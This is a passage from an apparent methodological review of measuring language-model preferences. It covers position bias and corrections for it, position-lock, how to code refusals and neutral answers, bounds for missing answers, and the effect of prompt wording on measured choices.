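Gemma 4 has the worst reflexivity score but the fewest trade-offs decided by position, while Llama 3.1 8B has the best score but more trade-offs decided by position. This happens because the score measures the bias in logits and ignores how strongly the model responds to the content. One extra percentage point of expected return moves Gemma 4's logits by about 1.5 and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.04. Dividing each model's average bias by this figure converts the bias into percentage points of return. Listing an option second affects Gemma 4's choices as much as adding about 0.4 points to its return, whereas listing it first affects Llama 3.1 8B's choices as much as adding about 4.5 points. The converted bias is more useful than the reflexivity score for judging how far position could distort a measured risk attitude.

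Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical, so the bias has no economic consequence. This contradicts their appendix, where 14% of trade-offs depended on position. Position has the most influence on trade-offs near indifference, which are also the questions that a study of risk needs most. The search for a certainty equivalent and the adaptive method of Mazeika and colleagues both concentrate on these questions.

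Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, found a similar pattern in Laya, a small model that scores all the listed options in one pass and generates no text. They asked it 951 questions, each with the options in several orders. Its answer changed with the order on 54% of questions in the third where it was least confident, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the third where it was most confident.

### Correcting for the bias

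Where logits are available, Buchanan and Foster correct each question separately. They take the A-minus-B logit gap in the original order and in the swapped order, and halve the difference:

corrected gap = ½ × (gap in original order − gap in swapped order)

Subtracting one gap from the other cancels the bias, which has the same sign in both because it always favours the same position or letter. The preference remains because its sign changes when the options are swapped. Adding the gaps cancels the preference instead, and half the sum gives the size of the bias.

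Suppose the gap is +3 when A is the gamble and +1 when A is the sure amount, so the model favours A both times. The bias towards A is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the corrected gap is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 in favour of the gamble. At temperature 1, a gap of 1 means the model would choose the gamble 73% of the time if position had no effect.

Averaging the choice frequencies gives a different result because the softmax curve flattens towards 0% and 100%. The model picks the gamble 95% of the time in the original order and 27% of the time in the swapped order, for an average of 61%. The bias raises the first frequency by less than it lowers the second. Under the softmax rule, the average always favours the option the model prefers but is too close to 50%. With the same preference and a bias of 5 instead of 2, the average would be 51%.

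This compression is most misleading when the bias is larger for some options than for others, because it can create a false difference between them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments on whether language models favour their own writing. Order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written, but 26% of its choices about other models' descriptions. Its own descriptions won 83% of the comparisons that came out the same way in both orders, but 63% of all comparisons. In the full data, the model therefore seemed to mark its own writing down by about 20 percentage points, whereas in the comparisons unaffected by order it favoured its own writing by 2 points. Utilities fitted to averaged win rates could have the same problem.

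The half-difference assumes that the bias is the same size in both orders of a question. It also requires logits or, if a researcher can only sample answers, frequencies that can be converted to log-odds. Frequencies of 0% or 100% don't work because their log-odds are infinite. If the model answers A every time in both orders, for example, the difference is undefined.

For closed models, Buchanan and Foster correct for bias towards A with one constant fitted across all questions, much as Wang and colleagues did when fitting utilities. This correction is rougher because the bias varies with the options. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias averaged 0.3 logits towards A on one set of portfolio pairs and about 1 logit towards B on random pairs from the same grid.

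Training can remove much of the position bias. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya on questions with shuffled options, and the share of questions whose answer changed with the order fell from 25.8% to 7.2%. Training on the same data without shuffling reduced it to 11.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from the extra training. Retraining is of little use for measurement, however, because it may change the model's preferences along with its position bias.

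### Position-lock and apparent neutrality

When the bias is strong enough, a model gives the same letter in both orders whatever the options are. This is position-lock, and Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that the usual remedy conceals it. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas without a right answer, which set values such as loyalty and fairness against each other. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times in Korean, 20 times in each order. To summarise how firmly a model took sides, Won and colleagues used an extremity index, averaged over the dilemmas:

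extremity = |P − 0.5| × 2

P is the share of the 40 answers that favour one particular side. A model that always picks the same side scores 1, and one that picks each side half the time scores 0.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in each of the two option orders. Because B stood for a different side in each order, P was exactly 0.5 and extremity was zero. An undecided model would get the same score. Counterbalancing kept the bias from favouring either side, but it also made a complete failure to respond to the content look like a balanced opinion.

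The three models with the lowest extremity also had the most locked dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 and gave the same majority letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 with 11 locked, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 with nine. The other six models scored between 0.77 and 0.95, with at most four locked. Across all nine, the correlation between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. Won and colleagues warn against treating this as a discovery, because a locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so the two measures have to move in opposite directions.

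Some dilemmas will also look locked by chance. If an undecided model with no position bias answers each dilemma 20 times in each order, it will give the same majority letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas, or about six out of 18. Won and colleagues therefore regard the lock as established for DeepSeek and Opus but not for Sonnet. However, counting majorities ignores their size. Forty B answers out of 40 are overwhelming evidence of a lock on that dilemma, but they count the same as two majorities of 11 to 9.

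### How the access route changes the lock

The three models with low extremity had originally answered through client programs, which add their own instructions and settings to the question. Won and colleagues then gave them the same dilemmas through the developer's programming interface (API) without those additions, and again through the API with reasoning enabled.

| Model | Measure | Client | API | API with reasoning |
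|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5 | Share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no middle result because it returned empty answers when given no room to reason. For all three models, the apparent neutrality came mostly from the access route. Won and colleagues claim only that the first column was not measuring values on the locked dilemmas, not that the last column shows the models' true values.

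Reasoning explains only part of the improvement, because it was off in both of the first two columns for Opus and Sonnet. The change of client produced the entire rise in extremity, and reasoning then reduced the lock further. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus reasoned on only 17.6% of the prompts. In a separate test, adding a typical agent's instructions to the API prompt shifted Opus's P by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13, so a wrapper's instructions alone can change the answers. Those instructions did not reproduce the client's particular results, and the exact cause of the lock in the client remains unknown.

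Reasoning made position bias worse in Buchanan and Foster's experiment. When they asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio, the average bias rose from 0.2 to 2.6 logits for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.7 to 2.1 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen 3 8B's bias grew and changed direction. The models also responded more strongly to returns, but not enough to offset the increase in bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of being listed first grew from the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of return to about 14. Whether reasoning helps evidently depends on the model and the task, so researchers need to check for position bias again after turning reasoning on.

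Newer models may still have the problem. In a later Korean batch with reasoning enabled, Claude Opus 5 repeated its majority letter on three of the 18 dilemmas, and three other Anthropic models did so on four. Won and colleagues take this as a sign that the lock persists, but the evidence is weak, because the same counts could arise if the models were undecided on a few dilemmas. In English, Opus 5 repeated its letter on at most one dilemma at any of five effort settings, and it answered by content even at the two lowest settings, where it produced no visible reasoning.

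Position-lock cannot explain why two models fall clearly on opposite sides of 0.5, because a locked model scores close to 0.5. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed in this way on ten of the 18 dilemmas, with both models at least 0.1 from the midpoint. On the dilemmas they did not answer by position, Opus averaged 0.62 (seven dilemmas) and Sonnet averaged 0.87 (nine dilemmas), so neither was neutral on them. These averages are probably somewhat too high as estimates for all 18 dilemmas, because a strong preference helps prevent position-lock.

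### Robust and fragile preferences

A locked answer can hide a real preference, and a researcher can sometimes recover it by making the model's answers more random. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) to choose between pairs of résumés and between wall colours for a child's room. They classified each pair by comparing the answers at temperatures 0 and 1, with both orders equally common:

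| Class | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile preference | The same position wins in both orders | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifference | The same position wins in both orders | Each option wins half the time |

In their example of a fragile preference, one option has a utility of 5, the other has a utility of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins. If random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's utility, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. It wins 62.5% of the time on average across both orders, which reveals the preference.

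At temperature 0, all 12 combinations of model and colour quality were locked to one position, which won at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, and in one résumé pair a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other. If such a model is locked to a position at temperature 0, it picks the less preferred candidate whenever that candidate is in the favoured position. Yin and colleagues call this choosing an inferior option, meaning only that the same model chooses it less often at temperature 1. The 98% figure overstates how common locks are, because Yin and colleagues selected colour pairs in which neither colour consistently won.

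Given two options, all three models tended to pick the first when both were good and the second when both were poor, but the quality level at which they switched varied. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first colour in the top two of four quality levels, but the first résumé only in the top level. With three options, it sometimes favoured the middle one, and at temperature 0 it picked the middle colour every time in the second-worst level. A correction for order estimated from attractive gambles could therefore have the wrong sign for unattractive ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with an internal standard and exaggerate the difference for whichever comes first, but they have no direct evidence for this and say it doesn't explain the preference for the middle.

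Yin and colleagues propose sampling many answers at a higher temperature in both orders, a remedy that follows from the softmax formula. In the earlier example with gaps of +3 and +1, the model always answers A as the temperature approaches zero, so the gamble is chosen in exactly half of the counterbalanced answers. Its share rises to 61% at temperature 1, but falls to 60% at temperature 2 and 56% at temperature 4 because more randomness also weakens the preference itself. With access to logits, sampling is unnecessary because two prompts are enough to compute the corrected gap.

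Some closed models offer neither logits nor a temperature setting. Won and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 has no temperature setting, and it still gave the same letter 40 times out of 40. When a model always gives the same letter, a researcher can change the options until the letter changes. Suppose the model prefers the sure amount to the gamble at $30 or more when the sure amount comes first, but only at $46 or more when it comes second. The certainty equivalent then lies between $30 and $46, and is near $38 if the bias is equal in both orders and utility is close to linear over that range.

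### What to run and report

Each two-option question should appear equally often in both orders, even if that means fewer repeats of each order. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment that compared one order with both orders, using six samples in each case, when GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. Six samples in one order reached 60.9% agreement, and three samples in each order reached 62.5%. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. According to the work they review, telling the model that the order is random does not solve the problem of order effects. With more than two options, it is usually enough to rotate the list so that each option appears in each position once. For four options, this takes four prompts, compared with 24 for every possible order.

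The researcher should store the letter, option order and raw text of every answer, and test each question for bias separately. If position and label have no effect, A should make up about half of the answers to a counterbalanced question, however strong the preference is. With 40 answers, at most about 4% of unbiased questions would produce the same letter 27 or more times. This test can distinguish an undecided model from one that favours a letter regardless of content, whereas counting how often the same letter wins a majority in both orders can mix up the two. Questions with identical options, asked in the same wording and covering both attractive and unattractive options, then show how the model breaks ties.

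A report should give the share of questions on which the model repeated its letter, the share expected by chance and, where possible, the size of the bias in the units of the options. It should state whether the published preferences are averaged frequencies or corrected log-odds, since the example above gives 61% by one method and 73% by the other. It should also give the model version, client, temperature and reasoning setting, because any of them can affect whether the model keeps repeating its letter. It should list questions on which the letter never changed as unmeasured and not count them as evidence of indifference.

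## Refusals, ties and answers that cannot be scored

When asked to choose between two options, some models reply that both are equally good, that the choice depends on the circumstances, or that they would rather not choose. Researchers have to decide in advance whether to force an answer, offer a neutral option, or let the model refuse and treat the refusals as data.

### Forcing an answer or offering a neutral one

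Forcing a choice gives complete data, but an indifferent model still has to print a letter. Mazeika and colleagues used prompts that ask for only "A" or "B". In pairs where neither outcome was a firm favourite, GPT-4o often chose A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. They interpret these order effects as the models' way of expressing indifference. That is plausible for near-ties, but it does not explain every position-lock. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on fewer of Won and colleagues' dilemmas through the API than through a client program, and changing the access route should not make a model less indifferent.

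Forcing a choice between lettered options can also hide a conflict between priorities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why people fail to choose. They may be indifferent because nothing they care about is at stake, as when deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or they may care a great deal but have conflicting priorities, as when deciding between their mother and 1,000 other people. In simulations of human choosers, forcing an answer when priorities conflicted made the inferred preferences less accurate, by a lot on some measures and a little on others. Letting the choosers report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed.

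A neutral option creates its own problem because models differ in how readily they choose it. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, trained small models on data that included examples of refusal. When offered an opt-out, some then took it on up to 95% of science questions, although opting out was never correct. Without the option, they were as accurate as before the training. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite error on selection problems with a "none of the above" option. When none of the other options was acceptable, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%.

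The rate of neutral answers is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is indifferent or has definite preferences. A researcher can find out how a particular model uses the neutral option by including questions where the right use is known. For example, "equal" is correct for two identical gambles and wrong for a sure $50 against a sure $10.

### How to code each kind of reply

Hung sorts replies into valid answers, deflections, hedges, refusals, malformed output and errors, and flags truncation separately because a truncated reply can still contain an answer. The table adds the two neutral answers and applies the categories to a choice between a sure $40 and a gamble.

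| Reply | Example | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Both are equally good." | A tie, kept in the data |
| "It depends" | "The gamble if I can play it many times, otherwise the $40." | Its own category; record the condition, then ask again with the condition fixed |
| Hedge | "There are good reasons for either." | No choice, and not a tie, since the model has not called the options equal |
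| Deflection | "What matters is which one you would like." | No choice; check whether the prompt made clear whose preference it asks for |
| Refusal | "I won't choose between these." | A refusal, counted separately for each question |
| Malformed | "Option 40" | A technical failure; repeat the question a fixed number of times |
| Truncation | Reasoning that reaches the length limit before any choice | A technical failure; raise the limit and repeat |

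Researchers should retry a question only after a technical failure. If they retry refused questions until the model chooses, a model that refuses nine times and then takes the gamble looks the same as one that takes it immediately. A single refusal is also a noisy observation, so a refusal rate over several runs is more informative than one reply. When Rath ran the same questions twice at a temperature of 0.3, 27% of one small model's refusals became stereotyped answers on the other run, but the figure was under 1% for two other models.

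Software that extracts answers can introduce errors. One common fallback rule takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the reply. Rath found that this rule would have contaminated up to 91% of the extracted answers for the worst-affected models, with almost all of those answers recorded as A. A researcher who used it would find a strong position bias that the model does not have. Hung decided not to take answers from the first line of truncated replies, because such replies had been off task in a pilot.

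A low overall rate of unusable replies can hide the fact that some models never answer certain questions. In Didenko and colleagues' study of cultural values, only 1.79% of 148,500 English replies were unusable, and 51 were explicit refusals. But four of the 20 models gave no usable answer to some scenarios, and these cases made up 43% of the unusable replies. Researchers should therefore report refusals by model and by question. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) does this by giving refusals a separate column at each level of pain or pleasure, so readers can check whether refusals become more common as the stakes rise.

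### When dropping ties is harmless

Many studies discard neutral answers and fit utilities to the rest. Whether this distorts the utilities depends on why the model gave a neutral answer. Flanigan and Si point to extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow ties, including one that Davidson published in 1970. If d is the utility of x minus the utility of y, Davidson's model can be written as:

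P(x) = exp(d/2) / T

P(y) = exp(−d/2) / T

P(tie) = ν / T, where T = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν

The number ν controls how often the chooser declares a tie. If ν is 2, options with equal utility tie half the time. With a utility gap of 2, the chooser picks x 53% of the time, picks y 7% and declares a tie 39%. Among the decisive answers, x wins 88% of the time, as the ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts for a gap of 2. Dropping the ties therefore loses information about how close the options are but does not bias the fitted utilities.

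This result holds only if ties depend solely on how close the options are. A model breaks that condition if it declines every question about death, however strong its preference, or says "it depends" whenever a question is abstract. The result also applies to fitted utilities, not raw win rates, which matters for the best-known experiment on neutral answers.

### "Mind the Gap"

*Mind the Gap* compares how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in abstract questions and in scenarios. Each abstract question names two values and asks which should take priority when they conflict. The scenarios are 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions, each labelled with the values it supports. When a model chooses an action, that counts as a win for the values it supports and a loss for the values behind the other action.

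In the forced format, the model must pick one side. The expanded format adds two options, one for treating both sides equally and one for "it depends" or "cannot decide". Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the replies into these four categories. The experimenters then dropped all neutral answers and ranked the values by win rate in the abstract questions and by Elo rating in the scenarios. They computed the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

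| Abstract questions | Scenarios | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers to the abstract questions were neutral. In the scenarios, Llama models mostly still picked an action, while versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers nearly every time. The comparison of correlations excludes models with more than 99% neutral answers.

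The second row is higher than the first because the expanded format removes many arbitrary answers. A forced model must answer even when it has almost no preference between two values, and option order or wording may then decide the answer, which adds noise to the win rates. The expanded format lets the model mark many such pairs as neutral, and dropping them leaves a cleaner ranking.

The third row also excludes neutral answers from the scenarios. If 90% of a model's scenario answers are neutral, only 300 dilemmas remain to rank 16 values, and noise in that ranking pulls the correlation towards zero. The remaining dilemmas may also be unusual, perhaps because one action is plainly unacceptable. Chance could explain the negative figures, since correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 items have a standard deviation of about 0.26 and fall below zero half the time.

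The rise to 0.7 reflects better measurement to the extent that it cannot come from selecting easier scenarios, since the scenario answers are the same in the first two rows. But the correlation covers only the preferences that a model states, and nearly half of the abstract answers were left out even for the most decisive model. It is no evidence that a model has a preference on the pairs it called equal, or that its conduct on those pairs is predictable.

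Ranking by win rate creates a further problem, because the values no longer have the same opponents. Suppose a model gives decisive answers about privacy only when it is paired with three unimportant values, and chooses privacy all three times. For truthfulness, the model gives decisive answers against the 14 values other than privacy, and chooses truthfulness 13 times. Privacy then ranks first with 100%, ahead of truthfulness with 93%, although the model never chose privacy over truthfulness. A Bradley-Terry fit would account for the strength of each value's opponents.

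To find out what caused the rise, a researcher could recompute the correlation from the forced answers, using only the pairs on which the same model was decisive in the expanded format. If the correlation rises to about 0.7, dropping the weak pairs explains the improvement. If it stays near 0.2, the new format must have changed the answers on the remaining pairs. The second result is plausible because the forced baseline followed an earlier study's protocol and the expanded format used newly written questions, so the wording may have changed along with the options.

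The experimenters also put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt and told the model to follow that order in the scenarios. The correlation rose modestly for a few models but fell for many, including the Claude models. This is only weak evidence against the rankings, because a strict order of 16 values is hard to apply to a complicated dilemma.

### When a neutral option changes little

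In other experiments, preferences persisted when a neutral option was added. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different types of source and let them reply "Can't be answered". Eleven ranked the sources in the same order as under forced choice. However, most of the models still chose an answer in most cases, so the option removed relatively few answers.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested ten open-weight models on comparisons with no right answer, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach mathematics. They then added "Prefer not to answer", always as the last option. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of answers favouring each side, and concluded that adding this option rarely changed the gap by more than five percentage points.

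Their own figures for gender do not support "rarely", since the gap moved by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark. It moved that much in 15 of the 20 combinations on the two benchmarks where models usually declined to answer, but in only eight of the 30 on the other three, where declining was less common. On one of the first two benchmarks, Llama 3.1 70B declined 91.9% of the time, and its gap among the remaining answers fell from 77 points to 33. This fits the contrast between *Whose Facts Win?* and *Mind the Gap*. A ranking can stay the same if the model seldom takes the neutral option, but if the model takes it often, the remaining answers are fewer and possibly very different.

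### Refusals depend on the question format

Hung used five instruments to ask eight models about 15 outcomes related to AI welfare, including shutdown and loss of memory. The table shows the main categories of reply.

| Model | Usable | Refused | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
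| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% |
| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% |

Claude's remaining replies were deflections (2.4%) and hedges (1.2%). Hermes's problem was mostly technical, as 32.4% of its replies reached the length limit. All eight models had passed a 50-question screening test, but it required them to engage with only half of the questions.

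The share of usable answers also depended on the instrument. A question asking directly for an exchange rate between two outcomes got usable answers 71.9% of the time and refusals 8.6% of the time, while a scale that described intensity in words got usable answers 92.3% of the time. A model's refusal rate on one instrument is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to another.

A reply only has to contain a score to count as "usable". On the exchange-rate question, all of Claude's scored answers and 96% of Gemini's were exactly zero. These answers pass every format check but cannot be used to rank the outcomes.

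A few missing scores can force a researcher to discard much more data. Only 5.3% of the 3,000 scores in Hung's design were missing, but the planned analysis needed a complete table. Hung had to drop Claude, Hermes and Llama, which made up 37.5% of the design, so the comparison of instruments covers only five models.

### What the missing answers could change

Suppose a model faces 100 choices between a sure amount and a gamble. It refuses 60 and takes the gamble in 30 of the other 40. The natural headline is that the model prefers the gamble 75% of the time. If r is the share of the 60 refused choices in which it would have taken the gamble, the share for all 100 is:

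0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × r = 0.30 + 0.60r

The data contain no information about r, so the overall share could be anywhere from 30% (if r is 0) to 90% (if r is 1). The width of this range always equals the proportion of missing answers, here 60 percentage points. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out this method for missing data in general.

Asking more questions does not narrow the range that the refusals leave open. The usual 95% confidence interval around 30 out of 40 runs from about 60% to 86%. With 10,000 choices and the same proportions, it would narrow to between 74% and 76%, but the refusals would still leave a range of 30% to 90%.

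The 75% headline figure assumes that the model would have answered the refused questions much as it answered the others. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* argues that such an assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is especially doubtful here because the model reads the question before refusing. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), for example, which compares models with European survey respondents, the two questions that people most often declined concerned their position on the left-right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. At least one model refused each of these completely, so both were dropped from the main analysis, which left a less contentious set of questions than the original survey.

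Common ways of filling in unusable replies can give estimates at either end of the range. As a check on their results, Didenko and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with the most common answer to that item. If the 100 choices were repeats of a single question, this would give 90%. Counting every refusal as a choice against the gamble would give 30%. Rath found a case where this second kind of error exaggerated an improvement. A retrained model appeared to have cut its stereotyped answers by 20 percentage points, but it committed to an answer on only 60% of the relevant questions, down from 99% before retraining. Among the questions it did answer, the improvement was under five points.

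Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. If the model would take the gamble in more than a third of the choices it refused, it would take it in most of the 100. A second wording can also narrow the range. Suppose the model refuses 40 of the same 100 choices under the new wording and takes the gamble in 20 of the other 60. The range is then 20% to 60%. If both wordings measure the same preference, the true share must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 30% and 60%, so the 75% headline figure is wrong. If the wording changes the preference itself, the ranges cannot be combined.

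All these calculations assume that the model would have had an answer if pressed. If it refuses because it has no preference, r does not describe anything real. A report should therefore give the three counts (30 for the gamble, 10 for the sure amount and 60 refusals) before any percentage that excludes refusals.

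## Sensitivity to wording and answer format

A model's preference for a sure $40 over a gamble should not depend on whether the prompt calls them "options" or "alternatives". To test whether it does, the researcher has to write several versions of the question and compare the answers, since repeating one prompt leaves the wording unchanged.

Some of the early evidence came from the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed studies that gave the test to language models and found that most had forced the models to pick a listed answer. Models answered differently when they were not forced. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how it phrased the question, and changed again when models could write freely. *Right vs. Right* (2024) put moral choices to several models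 in four phrasings, and leading models such as GPT-4o answered consistently only 60% to 80% of the time. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used the term "stability" for the assumption that a measured value belongs to the model and not to the design of the evaluation. They tested this assumption for surveys of cultural values and called for systematic robustness checks.

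### What to vary

| Change | Example | When it alters the question |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "the following options" or "these options" | "Prefer" becomes "would choose" |
| Answer labels | Yes/no, A/B or 1/2 | Rarely, if the prompt defines the labels |
| Negation or reversal | "Would you accept the gamble?" or "Would you decline it?" | The two questions are not exact opposites |
| Layout | A blank line, or a table in place of a sentence | Rarely |
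| Rating or choice | Score each option out of 10, or pick one | Ratings allow ties |
| Free text or one letter | A written answer, or "A" | Free text also leaves room to refuse or reason |
| Prompt language | English or Korean | The translation shifts the meaning, or suggests a user from another country |
| Persona | "You are a consumer" | Usually, because it changes whose preference the prompt asks for |
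| Reasoning | On or off | The question is the same, but the model decides in a different way |

A change is harmless if someone with a fixed preference who understood both versions would have to give the same answer to each. Applying this test takes judgement. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, had language models choose between two flights and accepted "Option" as a replacement for "Flight", but rejected "would you choose" as a replacement for "do you prefer" because the meaning might differ. *MillStone* (2025) provides three question templates for controversial issues, each with versions that put the position in favour first or second. The templates differ slightly in meaning, since the model has to say which position it supports in one and which statement it agrees with in another. Changes to answer scales need the same test. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*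 (2026) pairs each of 1,235 opinion questions with five reworded scales and six option orders.

Layout can change an estimate without worsening the statistical fit. Buchanan and Foster described their portfolios in three ways. One extra percentage point of expected return moved Qwen 3 8B's logits by 0.31 with the main prompt, 0.33 with a compact table and 0.19 with a neutral sentence. The fitted model explained about 90% of the variation each time, so a researcher who had tried only one layout could not have told from the fit that the estimate depended on layout.

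Translating Won and colleagues' 18 dilemmas from Korean into English changed models' answers substantially. Across the eight models tested in both languages, the share of answers favouring a given side moved by about 20 percentage points on average, and each model changed sides on two to six dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 was the least one-sided Anthropic model in both languages, so some comparisons between models may hold across languages even when the answers change.

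### The verdict, the word "no" and the last option

In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models' moral verdicts shift with irrelevant features of a yes/no question, a bias they did not find in people. When a prompt ends "answer yes or no", a bias towards "no" could reflect a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes, to choose the word "no", or to choose the last option listed.

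Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, uses crossed symmetrisation to separate the effects of answer order and wording. The researcher flips every irrelevant factor in balanced pairs and combines the flips in all possible ways. The table gives invented percentages of "yes" answers for one dilemma.

| | "Yes or no" | "No or yes" |
|---|---|---|
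| Do you approve of the action? | 50% | 70% |
| Do you oppose the action? | 10% | 30% |

A "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second both favour the action. The model therefore favours the action 50%, 70%, 90% and 70% of the time across the four prompts, an average of 70%. It says "yes" 40% of the time overall, which is a 10-point bias towards "no". "Yes" gains 20 points when it moves from first to last, so the last position adds 10 points and the first subtracts 10. In the standard prompt at the top left, both biases count against the action and lower the rate at which the model favours it from 70% to 50%.

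These four prompts cannot distinguish a bias towards the word "no" from a bias towards the negative verdict. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters, with A meaning "yes" in some prompts and "no" in others. Covering every combination of verb, letter meaning and letter order takes eight prompts. A model inclined to reject should favour whichever letter means "no".

Huang used 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues, and scored the lean from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). In the July 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning scored −0.32, of which −0.18 came from the answer's position and −0.14 from the word itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.86, with −0.33 from position and −0.53 from the word. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models were within 0.04 of zero. When the answers were letters, the pull towards a verdict was statistically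 indistinguishable from zero in six of seven model configurations and −0.02 in the seventh. The estimate for Haiku was imprecise (−0.16 ± 0.20), but for the other models the supposed moral shift almost disappeared. Position bias persisted with letters, and Haiku's grew from −0.39 to −0.57.

A later version covers 23 configurations of ten models and includes an exception. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a verdict pull of +0.42, so it picked the letter meaning "yes" about 71% of the time whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". Huang then rewrote the second question completely, instead of changing one word, so that it asked about the opposite course of action. The pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. "Approve" and "oppose" evidently do not work as exact opposites for this model, so much of the +0.42 depends on how Huang reversed the question.

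Huang also fits a formula that shows which dilemmas are vulnerable:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here P is the probability of a verdict, θ is the model's stance as measured by ratings, m is the push from the wording, s is larger for a less decisive model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. If m is 0.1 and s is 0.2, a neutral model (θ = 0) gives the verdict 62% of the time with one wording and 38% with the other. At a stance of 0.6, the figures are 97% and 92%. A set of easy dilemmas, where the model's stance is strong, can therefore make it look insensitive to wording.

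Reasoning reduced m for several Claude models but often reduced s as well. For Haiku's pull towards "no", m fell in size from 0.42 to 0.17 and s from 0.38 to 0.14, so the wording mattered on fewer dilemmas but had about as much effect when the options were exactly tied. Reasoning can also introduce a bias. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no pull towards either word with reasoning off, but a small amount of reasoning moved it towards "yes" by 0.17.

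### Dividing a change among several edits

A prompt has too many details for a researcher to test every combination. Mohammadi's method, first posted in March 2024 and since applied to 2026 models, assigns each edit on a chosen list a share of the change in the answer. In the main example, the model chooses between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose A from 44% to 53%. Mohammadi reads these probabilities directly from the model, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

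When several edits apply together, the effect of each may depend on the others. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, gives each edit its average effect over every order in which the researcher could add the edits. With two edits, x and y, this is:

credit of x = ½ × (effect of x alone + effect of x after y)

In a real example from Mohammadi's results, x is a $150 rise in the price of flight A and y is a bundle of ten harmless edits, such as replacing a comma with a semicolon. All effects are in log-odds of choosing A.

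| | Made first | Made second | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | −3.25 | −2.50 | −2.875 |
| Ten edits | +0.50 | +1.25 | +0.875 |

Making the edits first and then raising the price gives 0.50 − 2.50 = −2.00. Reversing the order must give the same total, so the edits add 1.25 when they follow the price rise. The two credits also sum to −2.00. The edits alone would raise the probability of choosing A from 44% to about 56%, enough to reverse the usual answer. They also reduce the effect of the price by about a quarter.

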